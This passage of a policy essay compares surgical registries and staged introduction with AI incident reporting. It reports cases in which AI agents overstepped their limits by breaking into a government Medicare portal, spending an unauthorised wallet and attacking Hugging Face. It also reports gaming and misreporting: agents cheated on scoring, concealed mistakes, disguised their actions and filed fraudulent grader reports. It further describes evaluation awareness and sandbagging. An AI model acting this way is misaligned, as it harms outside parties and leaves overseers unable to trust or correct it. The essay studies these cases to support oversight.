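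Most early registries record everyone who has a particular operation or device. A disease registry records everyone with a particular condition, including people who had another treatment or none. This makes it easier to see whether a new operation is better than the alternatives, or whether surgeons have begun offering it to people who don't need it. Hirst and colleagues prefer disease registries on scientific grounds but say they are hard to set up and rarely sustainable. As a compromise, they suggest a registry of all the treatments offered for one condition.

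### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal hip replacement, a metal ball turns in a metal socket. Surgeons expected these hips to wear out more slowly than ones with a plastic lining, and gave them to many younger, more active patients. But in some patients, the metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the muscle and bone around the joint.

The best-known failure was the ASR, which DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, began selling in 2003. It came in two versions, a cap fitted over the patient's own thigh bone and a full hip replacement. The Australian registry identified an unusually high revision rate for the cap in 2007 and for the full replacement in 2008. DePuy blamed surgeons' technique. It took the ASR off the Australian market in December 2009, giving commercial reasons, but did not recall it elsewhere at the time.

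In August 2010, DePuy received new figures from the registry for England and Wales. They showed that surgeons had revised 12% of the caps and 13% of the full replacements within five years of implanting them, several times the usual rate for hip replacements. The company recalled the ASR worldwide that month, after about 93,000 people had received one.

The Australian analysts needed about four years of data to see the problem, which is fast for an implant meant to last decades. The recall took another three years because the analysts could publish a warning but could not stop sales. Designers of an AI registry have to decide who must act on its warnings, and how soon.

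British data later showed that the trouble went beyond one brand. *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Smith and colleagues, 2012) analysed 402,051 operations, including 31,171 with a metal-on-metal hip. Surgeons had revised 6.2% of the metal-on-metal hips within five years. Those with larger balls failed sooner, an effect no surgeon could have seen in their own patients alone. Among younger women, the five-year revision rate was 6.1% for a large metal-on-metal hip and 1.6% for a hip with a smaller ball and a plastic lining.

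### Rectal cancer surgery in Norway

Norwegian surgeons reacted to a warning much faster. In October 2014 they began using a new operation for rectal cancer called transanal total mesorectal excision, or TaTME. Guided by a camera, the surgeon removes the rectum and the surrounding fatty tissue partly from below, through the anus. Surgeons hoped the better view deep in the pelvis would help them remove the whole tumour.

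By 2018 some Norwegian surgeons had noticed cancers coming back early and in several places at once, which is unusual. They stopped doing the operation nationally at the end of that year and audited every case. Wasmuth and colleagues (2020) published the results in *Transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer has been suspended in Norway*. Seven hospitals had operated on 157 patients, and the cancer had returned in the pelvis in 12 of them. Many patients had not been followed for long, so the team estimated the recurrence rate at 2.4 years. It was 11.6%, compared with 2.4% for patients in the national colorectal cancer registry. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk was nearly seven times as high, though the true ratio could plausibly be from about 3 to 15. Patients also needed another operation for a leaking bowel join about twice as often.

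Twelve recurrences across several hospitals over four years would have been easy to miss. The national registry gave the surgeons a reliable figure for ordinary surgery to compare them with, and the surgeons who saw the result could themselves decide to stop performing the operation.

The suspension may have partly reflected surgeons' inexperience with TaTME. Three of the seven hospitals abandoned the procedure after only five operations between them. Dutch surgeons later found a recurrence rate of 10% among the first ten patients at each of 12 hospitals, and about 4% among later patients at four of them. TaTME could therefore be acceptable when experienced surgeons perform it. Norway was still right to stop, because its patients were getting the results of inexperienced surgeons.

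### Bristol and the publication of results

Hospitals can also fail to act on the data they have. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies were dying after heart surgery in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, collected data on the deaths and raised the alarm, but the operations continued until 1995. A public inquiry concluded in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under the age of one had died than at a typical unit. It found that there was plenty of data that should have prompted questions years earlier, but no agreement about who was responsible for asking them.

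The inquiry recommended that the public be able to see how hospitals and their specialist units perform. British heart surgeons soon began publishing death rates, and within a few years the results of many named surgeons were available. Aylin and colleagues (2004) found that deaths after open-heart surgery on babies at Bristol fell from 29% in the early 1990s to 3% around 2000. The average across English centres also fell, from 12% to 4%. Bristol had hired a new surgeon and reorganised the service, so publication can't account for all of Bristol's improvement.

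### How registries go wrong

A registry can miss cases, and the missing ones are often the worst. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 operations and 30 fail. If it fails to submit 50 records (5%), and 15 of those are failures, the registry will show 15 failures in 950 operations. That is a rate of 1.6%, about half the true rate of 3%.

Another problem with voluntary registries is that careful surgeons are more likely to join. In 2017 an international registry of TaTME reported on its first 720 patients, from 66 surgical units that had chosen to take part. Surgeons seemed to have completely removed most of the tumours, and the results encouraged others to try the operation. The registry had not yet followed patients long enough to provide much evidence about recurrence.

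Funding is another weakness. Hirst and colleagues note that manufacturers often help pay for registries and are wary of showing their data to competitors. Australia has a sensible arrangement for joint implants. The government collects a levy from the makers and the surgeons' association runs the registry, so the makers can't withdraw the money when they dislike a result.

Publishing surgeons' results can also discourage them from operating on the sickest patients. Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed doctors there and found that 63% of the heart surgeons had become less willing to operate on the sickest patients, and 59% of the cardiologists had more trouble finding a surgeon for them. But in north-west England, researchers found that surgeons took on more high-risk patients after publication, and death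 rates still fell. Good risk adjustment probably helps if surgeons trust it. An AI developer would be similarly tempted, since it could lower its failure rate by training its model to refuse difficult work.

### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

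- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first three kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. Only the fourth covers near misses, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke such behavior.

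The short reports give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives them. That office or the attorney general can pass them on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The public can't obtain them under the state's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

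New York's RAISE Act will require the same four items (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), with a much shorter deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In Europe, developers of the most capable models must by law report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
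|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published July 2025 |
| What counts | The four kinds above | Close to California's approach, with the same definition of catastrophic risk | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
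| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

All three are designed to alert officials to emergencies. None records how many times the model was used, and most misbehaviour by AI agents falls outside them. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes this last point about a case from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki and filled it with messages to one another. Their behaviour fell into no obvious category in the European code.

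The developer also decides for itself whether an incident meets the definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how staff assess a possible incident, investigate it and then analyse whether any law requires a report. This is a reasonable first step, but outsiders can't check the incidents the company decides not to report.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI has gone further than these laws require. In September 2026 it began publishing cases in which its models had acted against instructions or without permission. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, have no fixed deadline.

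The company started this after Reuters reported an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed and confirmed only afterward. The agents had been posting on the German wiki since mid-May and had made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That might be a fair reason to leave a case out of a research paper, but a registry needs every similar case to show how common a problem is.

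By 16 October the list had 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, questioned whether it had permission to use the money, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and spent some of them.

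These reports are useful to other developers, as an account of a failed operation is to other surgeons. But they can't show how often such incidents happen, because a "case" can be one event or many. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one case in which a model left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints. This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent, but readers can't judge that without knowing how many notes the model wrote in total. In another case, models told their future selves to conceal mistakes, and OpenAI says only that this happened "many" times.

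Some of the cases also cast doubt on whether AI models can be trusted to keep the records. OpenAI uses AI models to grade the work of other models. The grader in the hospital data case did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. In the most recent case on the list, from 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The case with the best public timeline is a breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates.

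| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw that the agent used | 88 |
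| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards. After failing to get unpublished data from another agency, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions, and used it to read program files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and the government has since published the data the agent took.

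The delay mattered more than the data, because for at least 83 days the government did not know that the portal had a flaw the agent had already used. Anyone else who found the flaw could have broken in the same way. OpenAI's security team knew for at least 29 of those days. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

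Neither New York's nor California's reporting law would have helped. New York's is not yet in force, and the breach probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident in California because nobody was hurt. A report under either law would also go to American officials, not to the owner of the website. If similar deadlines had applied, a report would have been due by about 15 August under one like New York's, or by 27 August, two weeks before the email, under one like California's. OpenAI's own procedure puts cases involving other organisations on its slowest track, although those organisations have the most urgent need to know.

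A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Such a deadline also gives companies a small reason not to look. The remedy is to record both when each incident happened and when someone found it, and to publish the time between them. A developer that usually takes two months to notice a break-in has a monitoring problem, even if it then reports promptly.

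The Australian government also lost nine days after the email arrived. Governments could cheaply avoid most of that kind of delay if each had one address for urgent reports from AI companies and someone on duty to read them.

### Incidents without a denominator

Several organisations outside the AI companies collect AI incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each one by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people. METR relies mostly on public reports, though companies shared two of the incidents anonymously. It warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to notice. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news, so the number of entries depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover. The summary in its entry on the July break-ins, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment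 and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is labelled as AI-generated.

These lists are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they can't show which developer's models are safest or whether models are improving, because they don't record how much the models are used. Suppose one developer reports 20 serious incidents in 2 billion tasks, and another reports 2 in 10 million. The first has ten times as many reported incidents but a rate of 1 per 100 million tasks, compared with 20 per 100 million for the second. If the first developer detects half of its incidents and the second detects a tenth, the true rates are 2 and 200 per 100 million tasks.

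Without these figures, a company that publishes its failures looks worse than one that publishes nothing. OpenAI's list makes the company easy to criticize, and other developers may decide not to publish their own failures.

The billions of runs examined in OpenAI's retrospective review are a denominator of sorts, but they came from tests and training, not customers' work. The 19 published cases also aren't a count of the runs in which something went wrong. Dividing 19 by several billion would therefore give a reassuringly low but almost meaningless rate.

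### What a model registry would record

No registry of this kind exists for frontier models, so this is only a sketch. The best place to start would be agents that write software or act on outside computer systems, because their tasks have a fairly clear beginning and end, as a hip replacement does, and their mistakes can do real damage. Ordinary chats would add very little information for the enormous number of records they would create.

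Surgical registries need a form for every patient. For an AI agent that does millions of tasks a day, a registry would need only a monthly count of the tasks that went well and a full record of each one that did not.

| Item | What the developer would send | Counterpart in a joint registry |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly count | Tasks attempted, by model version, type of task and group of users | Every operation |
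| Dates | When the incident happened, when someone found it, and when the developer told those affected | Dates of the operation and the revision |
| Discovery | Whether a user, a monitor, a later review or an outsider found it | None |
| Task and permissions | The kind of work, and what the agent had permission to reach | Diagnosis and type of operation |
| Severity | A provisional score, which the registry's own reviewers check | Reason for the revision |
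| Later repair | Whether someone had to undo the agent's work within 90 days | The revision itself |
| Detection test | The share of deliberately planted failures that the developer's monitors caught | Audits of hospital records for missing cases |

The row on later repair could matter most. Joint registries work well because a failed hip leads to a second operation, which staff record anyway. Similarly, when a programmer reverses a change to software, the project's history usually shows it. If changes made by an agent were labelled with the model's version, a registry could count how many were reversed within 90 days, without asking anyone to report a failure. Records of deleted files being restored from a backup could serve the same purpose. Programmers also reverse changes for harmless reasons, so the raw rate would mean little, but a rise after a model update would be a good reason to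 investigate, as a high revision rate is for an implant.

This would miss harms that nobody repairs, such as stolen data. A hip registry similarly misses the harm to patients who live with a painful hip implant and never have it replaced.

A model registry could adopt the Australian rule for implants almost unchanged, adjusting for the type of task and the users' experience instead of age and sex. If the panel named a model, its developer would have to respond publicly within perhaps 14 days, either by restricting the model or by explaining why it had not. This deadline would be meant to prevent another three-year wait.

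The registry described so far is a registry of models, which resembles a registry of operations. A counterpart to the disease registry would record every instance of a certain kind of work, whether a person or an AI did it. For instance, a group of hospitals could record every change to their computer systems, who or what made it, and whether it later caused a failure. These records would show whether AI agents were safer than the people they replaced, which a count of AI incidents cannot do. Hirst and colleagues found disease registries hard to sustain, and this one would probably be just as hard, so it makes more sense for a few volunteer organisations than as a national scheme.

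### Privacy, trade secrets and fear of prosecution

An agent's logs can contain medical records, passwords and details of unreleased products. The registry would therefore hold only coded entries, and the developer would keep the full logs for a fixed period so that investigators could ask for them after a serious incident. California already has a similar rule for the safety documents that developers publish. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the original for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

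Companies would object most to revealing how many tasks their models do, because competitors could use the figure to estimate their sales. The registry could receive exact counts in confidence and publish only rates and broad ranges of volume. It shouldn't agree to hide model names, though. If the Australian registry had published one average for all hip implants, surgeons would not have known which one to stop using.

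Legal risk is the hardest of these problems. After OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach, Australia opened an inquiry that will consider whether the company committed a crime. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, the Los Angeles Times reported. Both governments may be justified, but a lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that admitting such incidents is dangerous.

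Aviation has had a partial answer since 1976 in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes. The regulator pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The regulator doesn't use the reports as evidence against the people who sent them, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person responsible reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents aren't protected, and the regulator can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

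An AI registry could use the same division. An independent body would run it, and neither prosecutors nor people suing the company could use reports submitted to it as evidence. They could still use the company's logs and staff testimony, so victims would lose little. Employees should also be able to report directly, since the staff who knew about the German wiki apparently felt unable to speak openly.

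However, protected reports can't supply a failure rate. NASA warns that its reports are voluntary and don't show how common a problem is. Aviation gets its rates from compulsory accident reports and records of hours flown. For AI, this suggests making it compulsory to report the monthly counts and the most serious incidents, and protecting detailed accounts of what went wrong and reports of near misses that would otherwise go unreported.

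The protection should depend on reporting quickly, as it does for pilots. With a deadline of ten days from discovery, OpenAI would have had until about 22 August to report the Medicare breach. The protection should also depend on telling the owner of the affected system, because a confidential report to a registry would not have closed the hole in the portal.

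## Where does the comparison with surgery fail?

### People who never agreed to the risk

A patient's consent helps to justify a dangerous first operation, because the person who might die has agreed to it and is also the person it might cure. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the developer and its customers stand to gain, while the stranger bears the harm without having agreed to the risk. The Australian government, for example, was not asked whether an OpenAI agent could try to get into its Medicare portal. The developer can't get consent from these strangers beforehand because it doesn't know who they will be. The partners in a limited release can accept a risk to their own systems, but not on behalf of everyone connected to them.

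At least one kind of surgery, like the release of a frontier AI model, can put third parties at risk. A transplanted pig organ could carry a virus that spreads from the patient to others, so US public health guidelines call for lifelong monitoring of recipients and for informing the people close to them. The patient must still consent, but regulators don't treat that consent as sufficient.

The template is therefore usable, but it has to change to account for the risk to outsiders. A developer could still start with a few users and record every result. It would have to count harm to outsiders too, and someone accountable to the public would have to accept the risk on the outsiders' behalf. Exceptions also become harder to justify. NICE could accept weaker evidence for patients with few alternatives because those patients bore the risk themselves. A company's urgent need for a model is a poor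 reason to endanger other people, unless the company's early use of it also protects them, as a power company's might.

### Harm before any release

The first use of a new operation puts one patient at risk, but an AI model can damage other organisations while its developer still regards it as an experiment. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was one the company used only internally. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do.

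Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, began exchanging messages through a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Most had already got the correct answers by cheating, but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had found them.

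In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much this mattered, and the company repaired the service and restarted the tests. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

In IDEAL's terms, all of this happened in the preclinical stage. The earliest stages of surgery's pathway can have the lightest rules, on the assumption that each stage exposes more people to risk than the one before. For these models, the preclinical stage was in one way the most dangerous, because OpenAI had turned down the safeguards and was asking the models to attack things.

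Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that companies should at first have to notify the government before training a frontier model, and later submit a safety case like those for nuclear power stations. Eventually they might need approval for each training run, as researchers do for some high-risk biological experiments and companies do for rocket launches.

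OpenAI has also tightened its rules. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions, before staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before giving it to more staff. After the summer's events, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

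Surgery's pathway fails as a guide to the first stage, in the laboratory, because containing the model matters more there than limiting the number of users. The pathway's later stages could still serve as a template if developers take their laboratory rules from elsewhere.

### Faults that every copy shares

If a surgeon in Leeds cuts the wrong duct, a surgeon in Bristol is no more likely to do so that day. Copies of an AI model run on the same weights, so an input that causes an error in one copy will often cause the same error in the others.

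Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are at work, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is about one in nine million. Now suppose instead that all the copies share a fault, which is triggered on one day in 10,000 by an event such as a change to a popular website. The average is still one failure a day, but on almost every day no copies fail, and on the day the fault is triggered all 10,000 fail together. A four-week limited release would record about 28 failures in the first case, but would have a 99.7% chance of recording none in the second.

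Surgeons implant thousands of devices of the same design, so many patients can share one fault, as they did with DePuy's metal-on-metal hip. But those hips failed over years, one patient at a time, which gave the registries a chance to notice. AI agents can also work together, which implants can't. METR found that the agents in the July attack reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent noted in its reasoning that a step was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

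Developers can test for this behaviour. OpenAI put two models in a setting much like the July tests. In 43% of sampled runs, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. The newer Astra did so in under 4% and arguably attempted contact in 0.2%. In another test, the models came across a simulated message board with instructions to do things such as disclose private information. Sol followed those instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests after the incident, and the tests don't cover communication between agents working for the same user, which OpenAI had also seen.

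One large advantage of shared weights is that a developer can fix every copy of a hosted model at once, whereas the surgeons who were injuring bile ducts had to learn the safer method one by one. A surgical stage limits the number of patients. Because copies of a model are not independent, an AI stage also has to limit how many run at the same time and what they can pass to one another.

### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

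Unlike surgeons, AI developers face people who look for weaknesses in their work in order to misuse it. Even a developer's repairs can help these people, whereas surgeons can publish a correction to an operation without that risk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

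Developers usually hire people to attack a model as a test. This is a good approach, but the testing can't be completed before release. Attackers keep learning, so a developer has to keep testing for as long as people can use the model.

A model's behaviour during tests is a harder problem. Surgical staff may take more care when someone is watching, but a model, unlike an operation, may itself recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use by showing them transcripts of both and asking up to five questions about each transcript. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google,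 the newest scored highest.

This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, not that they behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. That correlation could be a coincidence arising from which tests look most artificial. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a more direct experiment. When researchers deleted a model's reasoning about being tested, its covert behaviour increased, and when they inserted such reasoning, it decreased. Neither change accounted for all of the behaviour.

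Outside testers already find their results hard to interpret. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days, and OpenAI published the findings. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when the model was set to think for as long as possible. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of another frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

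Counting these remarks gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found significant rates of such awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. Written reasoning may also be getting less reliable as evidence. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For texts of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

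A model that suspects it is being tested could also look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, but AISI could not tell how much this explained the attacks.

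Progression criteria could make the problem worse. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that a model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities if it recognises that a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. It might also present itself as safer if it infers that its release depends on appearing safe, as it would at a stage gate. Surgeons have a similar incentive to make their results look good, so independent people should check them, but the operation itself has no such incentive.

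Agents can also interfere with the record. METR estimated that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July incident, an agent had successfully disguised something it had done, though only on a small scale. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of ability. IDEAL depends on a complete and honest series of cases, so an AI developer has to keep its logs where the model can't reach them.

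One response is to make tests more realistic. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often in the simulation than in the tool it was based on. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's past coding work and had Sol and Astra redo the last step of each. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra's improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on the test awareness it expressed.

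A limited release is a better answer to the problem of models that recognize tests, because its tasks are real and there is no test to detect. Test recognition weakens the evidence from earlier stages, which makes the limited release more valuable. The exception would be a model that behaved well with 200 companies and badly once it had a billion users. Nobody appears to have shown a model doing this, but any staged release would fail to catch it, because the behavior would not appear in the earlier stages.

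### What a developer cannot take back

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than an operation, which surgeons can stop offering but can't undo. Developers can't recall downloaded weights. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

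The same property is also a benefit. People who download a model can rely on it because no company can alter it or shut it down. AISI says the benefits and risks have to be balanced.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first take the hosted version through every stage and publish only at the end. That would preserve most of the template, but the last step would have no stopping rule. Theft has the same effect as publication, moving the model straight to the last stage without anyone deciding that it is ready. A developer therefore can't stage a release safely unless it can also keep the weights secure.

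### Months instead of years

A model released on a surgical timetable could be obsolete before it reached stage 2b. The cervical cancer trial took nine years to enrol its patients. OpenAI opened Sol to the general public on 9 July 2026 and released its successor, Astra, eight weeks later, on 3 September.

Slower stages would also give models with downloadable weights time to catch up. Epoch AI put their average lag in overall ability at four months in the first part of 2026, about twice the eight weeks between Sol and Astra. The lag in hacking ability is probably longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October. The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean the gap has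 widened again.

If a developer kept a strong hacking model from the public for a year, a downloadable model with similar abilities would therefore probably appear before the year ended. From then on, the restriction would deny ordinary defenders the tool while attackers could use the similar model. The criteria proposed earlier would take about eight weeks, roughly a third of the six-month lag. That delay seems acceptable, particularly if selected defenders have the model in the meantime. Holding a model back may also slow its imitators, since some developers train on the outputs of released models.

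The speed of AI changes the surgical template considerably but doesn't rule it out, because AI also produces evidence much faster than surgery does. A developer can therefore set the length of a stage by the number of tasks instead of by the calendar. This works for mistakes that show up at once, but not for slow harms, such as people gradually losing the ability to check an agent's work. No single version of a model will be in use long enough to reveal those harms, so researchers would have to follow a series of models, much as British analysts studied all metal-on-metal hip replacements together instead of one brand.

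### Rival surgeons, rival laboratories, rival states

One AI company's restraint protects people less than one surgeon's does, because a rival's reckless release can harm the careful company's customers along with everyone else. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. Surgeons also face competition. Adrian Kantrowitz transplanted a heart three days after Christiaan Barnard did, and surgeons who stuck to open gallbladder removal had to compete with colleagues who offered smaller scars. A surgeon who waits loses patients and perhaps some prestige, but a rival's recklessness does not endanger the patients who stay.

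Competition between states also makes staged release harder for AI than for surgery. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in powerful AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Falling behind in keyhole surgery carries no such military risk. Governments that take a similar view of AI will hesitate to slow their own companies down, even when evidence from a limited release supports doing so.

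On the other hand, there are far fewer AI developers to coordinate than surgeons. Belfield argued in 2024 that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three firms. Governments could supply the chips only to companies and countries that accept inspection. Downloadable models trail the leading ones by only months, which weakens this argument because companies outside the leading few are evidently getting enough computing power to stay close. Amodei wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. That might give the leaders more time to release models in careful stages, but it would give the excluded countries a reason to distrust any joint safety rules.

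Competition weakens the voluntary version of the template more than any other difference. IDEAL relies on journals, specialist societies and surgeons' consciences. American colon surgeons did hold back together for more than five years, but they belonged to one profession in one country and were not competing with a foreign military.

### Aircraft, cars and drugs as templates

Amodei proposes to model AI regulation on the laws that already control dangerous products such as cars, airplanes and drugs. The essay's main model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the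 release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The law would also include protections against political favouritism. Such protections would have been useful when the administration was approving Sol's first customers.

Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, because he thought rules written before the risks were clear would probably miss the important ones. The essay says that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities showed that the risks were real. But Amodei still warns, from Anthropic's experience with its own policy, that fixed lists of requirements can make a company put most of its effort into things that turn out not to matter, and that a law is much harder to correct than a company policy.

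The industries in Amodei's comparison follow very different rules from one another, at least in the United States.

| Template | Who decides before wide use | What happens when the product changes | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery (IDEAL) | Mostly the surgeons | Surgeons report each change, and expect many early on | Nobody can refuse |
| Aircraft | The FAA | The maker needs approval for significant changes to the design | Assumes that engineers know what makes a design safe |
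| Cars | The maker, which certifies its own cars | The maker certifies the new version; the government can order a recall | Acts mainly after harm |
| Drugs | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A new compound needs its own trials and approval | Far too slow |

Aviation regulation deals better than surgery with risks to outsiders and with faults shared by every copy of a design. The FAA's rules protect people on the ground as well as passengers, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type at once. They grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. US airlines could not fly it again for 20 months.

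The same case shows how certification can fail when a product changes. The 737 was a familiar aircraft, but Boeing had added software that could push its nose down. During development, Boeing made this software more powerful without fully informing the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements. IDEAL would at least have required Boeing to report the change and the reason for it.

AI developers change their products much more often, sometimes days before a launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that AISI could not properly test the final version. A certificate based on AISI's earlier tests would have applied to a version that OpenAI had since changed. Amodei's threshold has a related gap. Because it depends on the computing power used in training, it would catch a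 large new model but might miss an old one that became more dangerous when its developer connected it to new tools.

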